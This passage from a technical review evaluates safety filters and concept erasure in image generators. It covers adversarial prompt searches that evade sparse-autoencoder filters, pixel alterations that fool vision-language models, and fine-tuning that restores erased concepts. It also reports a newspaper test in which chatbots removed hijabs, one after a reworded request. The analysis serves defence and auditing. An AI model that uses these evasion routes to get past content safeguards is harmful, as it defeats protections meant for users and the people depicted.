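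Both STEREO and PARSE learn from the same kind of embedding search that is then used to test them. This is reasonable for a known threat, but it means the low rates show resistance only to familiar attacks. Miksa and colleagues cite recent attacks that get past erasure by choosing the starting noise instead of the text. Training on text embeddings gives no particular reason to expect protection against such attacks.

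### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

SAeUron suppresses concepts by multiplying SAE features by negative numbers during denoising. Cywiński and Deja attacked it with UnlearnDiffAtk and described its loss of unlearning accuracy as minimal, while other methods lost much more. They argued that competing methods mostly mask a concept, whereas SAeUron filters the activations. The version published at ICML 2025 keeps this claim and presents the results as a chart.

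Cassano and colleagues got a very different result when they tested SAeUron alongside SAEmnesia, their own supervised version. They used the same attack with the same reported settings, and added Ring-A-Bell. The table gives unlearning accuracy on the UnlearnCanvas objects, in per cent, before and after each attack:

| Filter | Prompt search with gradients | Prompt search without access |
|---|---|---|
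| SAeUron | 83.7 → 34.2 | 82.0 → 79.5 |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6 → 57.5 | 97.5 → 97.0 |

An unlearning accuracy of 34.2% means that a classifier recognised the forbidden object in about 66% of the attacked images. For SAEmnesia, the classifier recognised it in about 43%. Some of the remaining unlearning accuracy may come from images spoiled by artifacts.

When nobody attacked the filter, Cywiński and Deja reported 84.2% for objects, almost the same as Cassano and colleagues. The two groups' disagreement must therefore come from the attack or from what each group attacked.

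The most plausible explanation is that the searches differed in whether they had access to the SAE. SAeUron acts only where a selected feature is stronger than its average. A search whose gradients pass through the SAE can look for prompts that produce the object while keeping those features too weak to trigger the filter. A search run on the generator without the SAE does not select for weak features, so it will tend to find prompts that express the concept strongly and trigger the filter. The small losses under Ring-A-Bell are consistent with this explanation. A different mix of concepts could also explain the results, because SAeUron removes artistic styles much more reliably than objects. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

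There is little independent evidence. Cassano and colleagues repeat the same figures in their study of patch replacement, but several of the same researchers wrote both papers, so this isn't a replication. Xiahou and colleagues attacked SDXL-Turbo with prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk, and SAeUron did worse than its results on ordinary prompts would suggest. But UCE, which had done poorly on ordinary prompts, was among the best. An attacker can always use an ordinary prompt, so this result is better evidence that the attack is weak than that UCE is robust. Xiahou and colleagues similarly conclude that such attacks transfer poorly between models, and they call for tests designed for SDXL-Turbo. Their own method ranked second on average, behind ConceptPrune.

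On balance, the claim of near-immunity is wrong for attackers who can compute gradients through the filter, though it may well be right for those who can't. This distinction hardly matters for open models, because an attacker can remove the filter, as Cywiński and Deja acknowledge.

The realistic target is a hosted service, where Ring-A-Bell's results are more relevant and look good for the filter. But an attacker could still rebuild the filter, because SAeUron's code and trained SAEs are public, as is Stable Diffusion. The attacker could then search for prompts that evade the private copy and try them on the service. An operator could make this harder by training a private SAE, but how much harder is unknown.

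Patch replacement, which made suppressed images much cleaner, doesn't solve this problem. With SAeUron's features, accuracy under the gradient attack was 28.3% for patch replacement and 34.2% for steering. With SAEmnesia's feature, it was 56.2% and 57.5%. Cassano and colleagues emphasise that, with SAEmnesia's feature, the attack lowered accuracy less for patch replacement than for steering, but this is only because patch replacement started from a lower accuracy. Both methods use the same features to decide where to act, so if an attack keeps those features weak, the choice of method hardly matters.

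Kim and Ghadiyaram's Concept Steerers, which shifts the prompt's embedding, has the best main reported result of the SAE methods. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time on average, compared with 87% for the unprotected model. One reason may be that it adds the same vector to every prompt, so an attacker can't switch it off by keeping a feature weak. However, an attacker who knows the vector and can set the embedding can easily compensate for the shift. The 4.3% figure is good evidence that the method resists the adversarial prompts in that test, but weaker evidence that it would resist someone who searches for new ones with the steering switched on. Cassano and colleagues object that a filter confined to the text encoder is exposed to attacks that exploit deeper parts of the model.

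### Altered images

Altered pixels are a threat only where users supply the image, as in image editing and chat. A hosted generator runs its output classifier on the finished image before the user can alter it.

An image can change a great deal for CLIP without changing visibly for a person. For a small alteration δ, the embedding moves by roughly

e(x + δ) − e(x) ≈ Jδ

where J records how strongly each number in the embedding responds to each number in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that all of them influence the similarity to some concept equally, though some raise it and others lower it. Random noise of a given size mostly cancels out. Noise of the same size with every sign chosen to push the same way adds up, and its effect is larger by a factor of about √150,528, or 388. An attacker can use this to move a harmful picture away from "gore"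 in CLIP's space, or to make a chat model see something that isn't there.

SAE features have the same problem because the encoder computes them from the same activations. The Top-K rule makes it worse because a feature that is barely among the K strongest drops to zero if a small change lifts another feature above it.

Most published success rates measure how often an attack makes a chat model describe the wrong image. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that the M-Attack method fooled leading closed models more than 90% of the time. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues that reported success rates near 100% on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. These attacks do not need access to the target model, because an image alteration that fools publicly available encoders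 such as CLIP often fools other models too.

The same work introduces SAEgis, which turns the sensitivity of SAE features into a way of catching altered images. The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 features on activations from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open chat model, using 500,000 ordinary examples. SAEgis then works as follows:

1. It runs clean and altered images through the model and gives each feature a score for each image. The score is the feature's highest strength at any location, multiplied by log(1 + the number of locations where it is active).
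2. It selects the 256 features whose average score rises most from clean to altered images.
3. For a new image, it counts how many of the selected features are active at each location and takes the average.
4. It flags the image if this average is above a threshold, which the operator sets so that 2% of a separate set of clean images would exceed it.

The logarithm lets a feature be counted whether the alteration affects the whole picture or one small area. The strongest version averages the counts from the first block of the image encoder, a later block, and the network that connects the encoder to the language model.

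The researchers first tried a simpler method, flagging images that the SAE reconstructs badly. Clean and altered images had almost the same reconstruction error, although the dictionary used different entries to describe their activations. A filter that only looked for activations that the dictionary describes poorly would therefore miss these attacks.

SAEgis was tested with three attacks on two collections of everyday pictures and one of medical images. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of flagged images that had been altered, then the percentage of altered images that were flagged. For unfamiliar images, the selected features and the threshold came from a different collection. The last column shows how much the second percentage changed when the attack was new.

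| Detector | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three places | 97.7 / 97.0 | 93.1 / 96.2 | −1.0 |
| SAEgis, one place | 98.1 / 89.9 | 93.3 / 85.3 | −46.6 |
| Average activations, three places | 97.6 / 98.6 | 71.4 / 99.9 | −1.5 |
| PIP | 97.8 / 92.4 | 96.8 / 70.4 | −7.5 |

The average-activation detector compares a new image's activations with the mean for clean images and the mean for altered ones. PIP uses the attention patterns the model produces while answering an irrelevant question.

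Going by the precision and recall figures, the three-place version of SAEgis flagged about 8% of clean images in the unfamiliar set, while the average-activation detector flagged nearly half. This is one of the few comparisons in which SAE features generalised better than whole activations. It doesn't overturn the earlier results favouring linear probes, because the competing detector compared averages rather than using a trained probe.

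The 2% false-alarm rate holds only if the images being screened resemble those used to set the threshold. In the worst case, SAEgis flagged about 22% of clean images when the threshold was set on medical images and tested on everyday ones. Even at a 2% false-alarm rate, if one upload in a thousand has altered pixels, fewer than 5% of flagged images will be altered ones.

Tests on new attacks show why features from one place in the model are not enough. The researchers chose features using an attack from 2023 and tested them on M-Attack and another method from 2025. In one collection of everyday images, features from the connecting network alone caught 35% of those altered by M-Attack, compared with 91% for features from the encoder's first block and 99% for all three places together. Early layers respond to fine textures, which different attacks disturb in similar ways, while the effects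 deeper in the network vary more.

The two newer attacks activate almost the same features in the first block, so testing on both is closer to testing on one unseen attack than on two. The researchers also avoided the newer Qwen3-VL models, which feed visual information into several layers of the language model and would have made the layers harder to compare. Most importantly, none of the three attacks was designed to evade SAEgis. An attacker who knew the 256 features could look for alterations that fool the model without activating those features, much as a gradient search seems to do with SAeUron.

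SAEgis detects whether an image has been tampered with, not whether it is harmful. It should therefore miss an unaltered photograph of a killing, and it should flag a harmless image if someone has altered it. It is best used to protect another filter by catching images that have been changed to get past that filter.

### Does the protection survive attack?

The fifth premise of the case for internal filtering was that the protection survives deliberate attacks. The evidence reasonably supports this for one kind of attacker, a user who can only type prompts into a hosted service and can't reproduce the filter. Even for this attacker, the best evidence for SAE features comes from tests on everyday objects, and nudity or violence could be harder to filter.

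If an attacker can compute gradients through the filter, the premise fails for both SAE methods that Cassano and colleagues tested. The premise holds up better for erasure, but only where developers attacked their own model and erased what the attack found. Careful editing without such training also helps, as with BARRIER and PARSE's word lists, though a prompt search still succeeded 38% and 27% of the time, respectively. None of this robustness comes from interpretability. Named features help engineers understand what the filter detects, but attackers can use the same information to avoid detection.

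## Over-removal of harmless content

A filter that blacked out every picture would resist all attacks but be useless. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* that the more deeply a method erases a concept, the more it tends to damage everything else.

Over-removal happens when detecting, suppressing or erasing a concept also removes harmless content or lowers general quality. A model can lose concepts close to the target or unrelated to it, produce worse images overall, or refuse harmless requests.

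### What causes each kind of loss

Neighbouring concepts suffer because their directions overlap with the target's. Suppose that a filter projects out the target's direction t, and that a harmless neighbour has the direction n. Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is ρ. The filter turns n into n − ρt, whose component along n is

1 − ρ²

A concept with ρ = 0.1 keeps 99% of its strength, one with ρ = 0.6 keeps 64% (as "person" did in the two-vector example), and one with ρ = 0.9 keeps 19%.

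Many concepts take up several directions. Gong and colleagues measure how far two such concepts overlap with

overlap = ‖VₘᵀVₙ‖² / min(Kₘ, Kₙ)

The columns of Vₘ and Vₙ are the perpendicular unit vectors that make up each concept, and Kₘ and Kₙ are the numbers of these vectors. The squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 when the concepts have nothing in common and 1 when one lies entirely inside the other. Gong and colleagues use it to avoid correcting the same direction twice when they suppress several targets, but it also describes damage to a neighbour. When each concept has only one direction, the overlap equals ρ², which is exactly the share the neighbour loses.

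Editing one concept can also degrade unrelated ones. UCE rewrites matrices that process every word of every prompt, but it protects only the words on its preservation list.

An intervention reduces image quality in general when it produces activations that later layers weren't trained to handle, as SAeUron's artifacts showed. The damage also grows with the number of targets. When Xiahou and colleagues combined their edits for nudity and Van Gogh, both concepts stayed erased, but FID worsened from 90 to 106 for the nudity edit and from 77 to 86 for the Van Gogh edit. Gong and colleagues compared four methods for removing celebrities. A classifier recognised 90% of the other celebrities with the unmodified model, 86–89% after the methods removed ten celebrities, and 79–83% after they removed 50.

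Refusals have a different cause, since the model may be able to answer. A detector may flag a concept, such as a bare chest, when the operator only wants to block harmful uses of it. A filter may also make the model more cautious in general, although DACO raised over-refusal only slightly.

When concept erasure leaves a model unable to depict something harmless, the model usually returns a coherent picture of something else. The user may then blame the prompt, whereas a refusal would at least make it clear that something went wrong.

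### The UnlearnCanvas results for objects

Cywiński and Deja compared SAeUron with nine other methods on the 20 kinds of object in UnlearnCanvas, and took the other methods' results from the benchmark. The table shows results for six of the ten methods, in per cent. "Styles kept" is the share of images whose artistic style the classifier still recognised after the method removed an object.

| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
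|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 56.1 |
| ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 64.1 |
| EDiff | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 | 76.4 |
| SHS | 80.7 | 81.2 | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| SAeUron | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 | 83.7 |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |

UCE removes the target most often but also does the most damage to other content. SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights that matter most to the target, removes it seven points less often and preserves almost everything else. SalUn achieves the best balance in this comparison without using interpretable features from a concept dictionary.

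SAeUron loses almost a quarter of the styles when it removes an object. When it removes a style, it keeps 98% of the objects and 99% of the other styles. One likely reason for the difference is that it needs much larger negative multipliers to remove objects.

Most of this doesn't show in the average. EDiff and SHS, two other fine-tuning methods, have almost the same average, but EDiff keeps nearly all the objects and loses half the styles, while SHS loses some of both. Worse, two of the three numbers in the average favour leaving the model unchanged. If the classifier recognised every image, a method that did nothing would score about 0, 100 and 100. Its average would be 67, higher than that of UCE or ESD. FID also does little to distinguish the methods, since SalUn and SAeUron both score 61.

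Cywiński and Deja give no results for the unmodified model, so it may also get some of the missing objects and styles wrong.

### Neighbours and indirect descriptions

The other objects in UnlearnCanvas are mostly not close relatives of the target. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, built a benchmark of 206 concepts that tests close relatives separately. For each target, ChatGPT picked the five most similar concepts, such as a motorbike for a bicycle. ChatGPT also wrote descriptions that never name the target, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. These are the results for everyday objects, in per cent:

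| Method | Target absent, prompt names it | Target absent, long description | Random objects kept | Similar objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5.7 | 23.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 61.7 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 73.8 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 70.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

All three methods lost far more of the similar objects than of the random ones, yet the target still appeared in 26–38% of the images made from long descriptions. The edits weakened the motorbike along with the word "bicycle", but still let through a bicycle that the prompt described in other words. Making the edits stronger or weaker can't fix both faults, because they are too broad and too narrow at once.

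FID would not have revealed the damage here either. ESD's FID improved from 42.9 to 34.8 even though it lost a fifth of the similar objects. UCE kept 93% of random objects, compared with 39% on UnlearnCanvas, so a method's results on one benchmark don't reliably predict its results on another.

An earlier benchmark, *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025), sorted neighbouring concepts by their relation to the target and also found that erasing the target affected related concepts. AdvUnlearn, one of the methods that train against attacks, did slightly better than others on some of these relations.

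Dog breeds are a harder test than bicycles and motorbikes. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of removing the Chesapeake Bay retriever by asking for other breeds, on a scale where the unmodified model scores 100%. The other breeds stayed recognisable in 42% of images with one version of ESD and in 79% with NLCE, the paper's own method. GLoCE reached 74%, but largely because it failed to remove the retriever, which it still produced in 84% of attempts, compared with 16% for NLCE.

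NLCE's main step removes the target and then puts back whatever the target shares with its neighbours. In simplified form, it multiplies the keys and values in cross-attention by

P = I − βP_target + γP_neighbours P_target

where each P with a label projects onto the directions of those concepts, and β and γ set the strength of the removal and the repair. Take "nudity" as the target, "person" as the neighbour, and β = γ = 1. Plain projection turned "person" from (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48), whereas this formula gives (1, −0.48). The person is back at full strength, though with a stray negative part, and "nudity" becomes (0.6, 0), a weaker "person".

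The repair works only for neighbouring concepts on NLCE's list. NLCE builds this list by searching Wikipedia titles for concepts similar to the target and dropping those that are abstract or have few page views, so an obscure breed would get no protection.

Chatthee and colleagues set a stricter condition by hiding the neighbours from every method until the test. They conclude that preserving close peers, such as Will Smith after Barack Obama is erased, "remains unsolved". Their own method limits the damage by requiring the erased concept to keep a set share of its original similarity to a broader one. If "nurse" starts at 0.9 similarity to "professional" and "street performer" at 0.4, a share of 80% means they must stay above 0.72 and 0.32. A single fixed limit would be too loose for "nurse" or too strict for "street performer".

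Removing a concept can also harm the broader class it belongs to. Gong and colleagues removed Snoopy and checked whether the model could still draw dogs, using FID to measure how far its dog pictures had moved from the original model's. GRACE scored 24.5, ESD 35.2 and MACE 75.4, but a large change doesn't necessarily mean the pictures no longer show dogs. MACE did poorly here but fairly well in EMMA, and Gong and colleagues were testing it as a competitor.

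None of these results concerns nudity. Chatthee and colleagues could test their nudity edit only on general images, because there is no standard set of comparable harmless concepts. Building one would require deciding whether to include swimwear, breastfeeding and marble statues.

### People, art and medicine

When a filter removes nudity, the harmless concept it is most likely to remove as well is the person. Xiahou and colleagues' method sometimes deleted the whole human subject on a standard set of nudity prompts. On adversarial prompts it more often put clothes on the person, and on ordinary prompts people appeared normally. Images without a person pass a nudity classifier, so the deletions count towards the method's high removal rate. Some of its images still contained sexually suggestive elements, because the method targeted nudity rather than sexual content in general.

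If most of the prompts that trigger such a filter describe women, it will also delete women most often. Wei and colleagues measured a related bias by comparing images for "a person" with images for "a man" and "a woman". A positive score meant that the images for "a person" looked more like those for "a man". Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.005. Erasing concepts with ESD raised the score to between 0.007 and 0.014 in all five of EMMA's domains, even when the erased concept was a household object.

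These shifts are tiny, and they are in who appears by default, not in how well pictures of women turn out. The evidence on ethnicity is even weaker. Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplified ethnic bias. But in their main results, ESD's score for Black people fell from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028, and its score for Asian people never rose.

The losses are clearer for artistic styles. In EMMA's tests with randomly chosen styles, the unmodified model produced a recognisable style 67.5% of the time. Erasing a different style reduced this to 31.3% with ESD and 39.7% with UCE, but only to 62.4% with MACE. Erasing one object affected other objects far less. Styles probably overlap more, since each one affects the whole picture.

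Medical images are probably at high risk for the same reason. A nudity filter can catch clinical photographs, like the one in the dermatology textbook, and images of surgery look much like gore. EMMA covers objects, celebrities, styles and logos but not medicine, so a hospital's supplier would have to test on its own medical images.

### Harmless images damaged for each harmful one stopped

An operator needs to know how much harmless material a filter spoils for each harmful image it stops. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of harmful requests that the filter newly stops, and d the share of harmless requests that it damages. Then

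harmless images damaged per harmful image stopped = (1 − p)d / (p·s)

EMMA's results for unsafe content allow a rough estimate, because they include the unmodified model. Here s is the rise in the share of clean images when the prompt names an unsafe category, and d is the fall in the share of harmless concepts that the model still draws correctly. EMMA tests unrelated objects and safe lookalikes of the unsafe content separately. The last two columns assume that 1% of requests are harmful:

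| Method | Harmful images stopped (points) | Unrelated images lost (points) | Lookalikes lost (points) | Damaged per harmful one stopped, 5% of harmless requests are lookalikes | Damaged per harmful one stopped, all are lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 33.4 | 2.9 | 15.1 | 10 | 45 |
| MACE | 34.3 | 0 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 18 |
| UCE | 15.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 13 | 8 |

On a general service, ESD would spoil about ten harmless pictures for each harmful one it stopped, and MACE about one. On a service for life-drawing classes, where nearly every harmless request is a lookalike, UCE would spoil the fewest harmless pictures per harmful one stopped, but mainly because it stops so little. If 10% of requests were harmful, every figure in the last two columns would be one-eleventh as large.

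When harm is rare, small errors in d have a large effect on the over-removal figure. MACE's measured loss of unrelated images is zero, but the test could have missed a small loss. If the true loss were half a point, MACE's over-removal figure on the general service would rise from 0.9 to more than 2, about the same as for the hypothetical detector described earlier.

Intervening less often can reduce the damage to harmless content, and GRACE does this with a gate. When Gong and colleagues switched the gate off, the nudity rate stayed at 0%, but FID on ordinary captions worsened from 19.3 to 27.5. The gate therefore protected harmless images without weakening removal in that test.

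Whether the ratio is acceptable depends on how harmful the blocked content is. An operator might accept ten spoiled landscapes to stop one sexual image of a child, but not to stop one bare shoulder.

### Who decides where a concept ends

These calculations assume that people agree on which images are harmful. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) describes a case in which they don't. When the Guardian asked chat assistants to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman, ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini refused, citing consent, but produced a picture without the hijab when the newspaper asked it to make her look more "western". Claude, which has no image-editing feature, said it would not remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove the dress from a picture of a woman, although Grok offered to change it to underwear.

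ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing a dress exposes the body, while removing a hijab only changes a head covering. When the Guardian pressed the point, the chatbot's response was that uncovering the hair of someone who wears a hijab can indeed violate her privacy or religious practice. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. This was a small test by journalists, but the boundary it showed follows one idea of nudity and leaves out other ideas of modesty. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US think tank, told the newspaper that such edits may not clearly break platform rules but are still harmful.

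The boundary between harmful and harmless content inside a model depends on many choices. Kim and Ghadiyaram set it with a list of words for nudity, and DACO's developers left it to a language model with written instructions. Chatthee and colleagues ask the user to name the replacement for an erased concept and call the choice inherently subjective. "Barack Obama" could become "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", and each preserves something different. The people who label a benchmark's images then decide whether the result counts as a success.

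A named, adjustable dictionary has advantages over a classifier with one threshold. Lowering a nudity threshold would block more swimwear but would never catch the hijab edit, because a woman with uncovered hair is not nude. A dictionary could have separate entries for nudity, swimwear and religious dress, each with its own setting. A filter could also use the dictionary to compare the uploaded picture with the edited one and flag a sharp fall in the "hijab" feature, a change that neither picture shows alone. Critics could dispute a particular entry, and a service could use different settings in different countries.

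But the settings would be less independent than they look. If "nudity" and "swimwear" overlap, turning one down weakens the other, and a feature's name is poor evidence of what changing it will do. Easy adjustment also makes misuse easier. Cywiński and Deja warn that someone could use their method to promote harmful content, and a government could as easily use such a method to suppress images of hijabs altogether. A feature also doesn't show whether the woman in the picture asked for the edit.

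A single threshold is also a weak baseline. An operator can give a vision-language model a written policy that covers religious dress, show it the request and both pictures, and revise the wording when someone objects. This doesn't change the generator, and the people affected can read the policy without knowing what a feature is. A written policy is probably the better tool today for disputes like the one over the hijab. A dictionary would be more useful for showing engineers which harmless concepts lie close to the one they are about to remove.

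## Auditing whether a concept is gone

An audit uses a set of tests to check a claim about a model. Its conclusions depend on what the auditor may inspect or change. The claim may be that ordinary prompts no longer produce a concept (erasure) or that no tested route does (removal). One clear counterexample refutes a claim of removal, but however many attempts fail, an untested route might still produce the concept.

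| Audit | Access needed | If the concept appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output audit | Prompts and finished images | Erasure failed on those prompts | Erasure holds for similar prompts |
| Recovery audit without training | The model's files | The model can draw the concept with some help | The tested kinds of help are not enough |
| Recovery audit with fine-tuning | The model's files and some computing power | The concept is cheap to restore | The tested training did not restore it |

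Recovery audits use many of the same techniques as attacks, but an auditor may also use resources that no attacker would have, such as a private copy of the original model. A successful recovery therefore doesn't always mean that users could recover the concept.

### Counting flagged images

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* established the method that later audits of nudity in model outputs followed. It generates 4,703 images using the I2P prompts and their fixed random seeds, then compares the number of NudeNet detections before and after the edit.

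Even if none of n test images contains the concept, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 4,703 images, that is about 0.06%, or 640 in a million. This limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

The detector usually introduces larger errors. NudeNet gives each body part it finds a confidence score, and researchers choose how high the score must be and which parts count. These choices differ across the following four papers, so their nudity rates are not comparable. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts any exposed part with a score above 0.45 as nudity. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 and includes feet, armpits and bellies. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and counts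 only female breasts, genitals and the anus. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses 0.8 because NudeNet gives many false alarms at lower thresholds.

The choice of body parts can even reverse a result. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports detections on I2P for a generator that builds images from coarse to fine:

| Model | Armpits, bellies and feet | Breasts, buttocks, genitals and anus | Total |
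|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 711 | 331 | 1,042 |
| UCE | 288 | 358 | 646 |
| ESD-u | 205 | 91 | 296 |

UCE cut total nudity detections by 38%, but all of that reduction came from armpits, bellies and feet. Detections of more explicit body parts rose slightly.

NudeNet also detects body parts that are not there. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases in which a stricter test found no recognisable explicit anatomy. Male torsos, suits of armour, puppets and blurred patches that looked like censorship caused false alarms. On a labelled set, the stricter test gave no false alarms but missed four of 19 positive images.

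Newer generators may make the problem worse. In *TEA* (2026), NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images that an unedited Flux model made from a set of adversarial prompts. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge image safety, rated 11.5% of the same images unsafe. Part of the gap comes from the tools' different standards, but *TEA* also shows clear false alarms and suggests that Flux's realistic skin texture may trigger NudeNet. This makes NudeNet counts on Flux, such as those given earlier for Meta-Unlearning, harder to interpret.

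In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) concluded that commonly used measures cannot accurately reflect what an edit has done. They trained a new detector on both real and generated images.

### When the judge of image quality is wrong

An output audit should also check whether the images are still usable. The artifact rates given earlier for SAeUron and SAEmnesia came from a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Cassano and colleagues compared its verdicts with the majority view of 18 people on 150 images. The table shows the percentage of images judged to have artifacts:

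| Images from | People | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| SAEmnesia | 90.7 | 39.5 |
| SAEmnesia's feature, patch replacement | 10.0 | 14.0 |

The automated rater flagged clean images and missed most of the damaged ones. If a share p of the images is flawed, and a rater catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, it reports a rate of

q = pc + (1 − p)f

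The unmodified images give f = 0.10. For SAEmnesia, this gives 0.395 = 0.907c + 0.093 × 0.10, so c is about 0.43. The same c and f predict a rate of 13% for patch replacement, close to the 14% measured with Qwen2-VL. A rater with these error rates would measure a real difference of 81 percentage points as about 26.

Patch replacement's advantage is therefore probably larger than it appears from the automated rates, and SAEmnesia's steering does more damage. These error rates don't apply exactly to the main experiment, in which Qwen2-VL flagged only 2% of unmodified images. An auditor should have people label a random sample from each method being compared, including images the detector didn't flag.

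### Giving an erased model some help

A model that can still draw a concept can pass an output audit by avoiding it. Lu and colleagues tested for this by helping edited models draw the concept in various ways, without changing their weights. In one test, the original model starts an image of the concept and the edited model finishes it. In another, the auditor adds extra random noise during generation to produce a wider range of images, and keeps the result closest to the concept.

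The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object or style. It includes results from a prompt search (UnlearnDiffAtk) for comparison.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Prompt search | Original model does first 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
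| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

RECE looks almost as thorough as gradient ascent in the prompt search, but when it finished images that the original model had started, it produced the erased concept 45% of the time. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend several kinds of test. The choice of sampler also matters. With two standard samplers that add some noise at each step, the concept appeared in 13–21% of images from the ESD and UCE models. An output audit that uses only a sampler without added noise could fail to detect the concept.

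The help given to a model during an audit can also contain the concept being tested for. Lu and colleagues covered part of an image and asked each edited model to fill the gap. A classifier recognised the concept in 62–69% of the results, compared with 78% for the original model. But the classifier was applied to the whole image, including the part that was never covered, so it could recognise the concept even if the model had filled the gap with a blank patch.

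The test with a half-finished image has a better control. The original model's first ten steps may settle much of the layout, but the gradient-ascent model produced the concept from the same kind of start only 3% of the time. The models that succeeded must therefore have contributed something beyond the start itself.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) describes a search for starting noise from which a model rebuilds an image of a concept that was erased from it. It also checks how likely that noise would be in normal use, because very unusual noise could itself carry much of the image. Across many erasure methods and concepts, the search found likely starting noise from which the model rebuilt such an image.

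### Training the concept back in

If a little training restores a concept, the erasure gives weak protection in an open model. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested this on ten objects and five artistic styles. One test reverses ESD's training objective. The other uses DreamBooth, a common way of teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. For the objects, the percentage of images that a classifier recognised was:

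| Edited with | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Each kind of training took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card for the one object that was timed. Anyone who can fine-tune an open model could run this training, whatever the edit did to the original knowledge.

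It is harder to tell whether the training revived old knowledge or taught the concept again. DreamBooth trains the model on pictures of the concept. Afterward, the ESD models' average style score was 0.67, three times the original model's 0.22, so at least some of that result came from new learning. Reversed ESD needs no pictures, but it would also supply information about the concept if its training targets come from the original model. The published formula appears to take them from there, although the text refers to signals inside the erased model.

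A good control would be a model that had never learned the concept, given the same training. If the erased model relearned the concept much faster than the control learned it, that would be evidence that some knowledge of it had survived. Liu and Zhang's results include no such control.

*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on unrelated subjects can weaken an erasure or even partly reverse it. A user who only wants to teach the model to draw a pet could partly undo its safety edit by accident.

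Li and colleagues trace the return of erased concepts to attention heads that change little during ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an erased model moves the outputs of these heads back towards those of the original model. Their method leaves these heads alone and erases the concept in other parts of the network, which made the erasure last longer. An audit of one model file therefore doesn't show whether the concept is still gone in later versions.

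### Adding back a concept signal

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, use a concept dictionary to audit erasure. Their method, SAE-Audit, is white-box, meaning that it reads and changes activations. It needs both the original model and the edited one, and works in five stages:

1. The auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene. The audit keeps a case only if the original model draws the cat when asked, draws no cat for the dog prompt, and the edited model no longer draws the cat.
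2. The auditor trains an SAE on the original model's activations and uses it to read both models, so that each feature means the same thing in both.
3. For each feature, the auditor measures how much its strength differs between the two prompts. If the difference for a "whiskers" feature is 2.0 in the original and 0.2 in the edited model, the edit has removed 90% of the response. The audit selects features that responded consistently to the concept before the edit and lost most of that response afterwards.
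4. The auditor combines these features' original responses into one fixed signal v and adds it to the edited model's activations, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The signal is the same for every prompt.
5. The auditor compares the resulting images with those from a control signal that puts the same values on randomly chosen features.

Shi and colleagues applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six erasure methods and 13 concepts, for a total of 78 concept-method pairs. The concepts were four objects, four artistic styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. They counted a pair as recovered if an automatic detector found the concept at least 20 percentage points more often with the concept signal than with the random one, and the difference was statistically significant. They tested on scenes they had not used to choose the signal.

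Eleven pairs of method and concept had too few eligible cases for the recovery test, mostly because the edited model still drew the concept when asked. SPEED, one of the six methods, was excluded for seven of its 13 concepts. Erasure failed outright in 21% of all 15,600 candidate cases.

Of the remaining 67 pairs, 40 showed recovery. These included 26 of 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted content. The table gives some of the detection rates in per cent, first with the concept signal and then with the random one:

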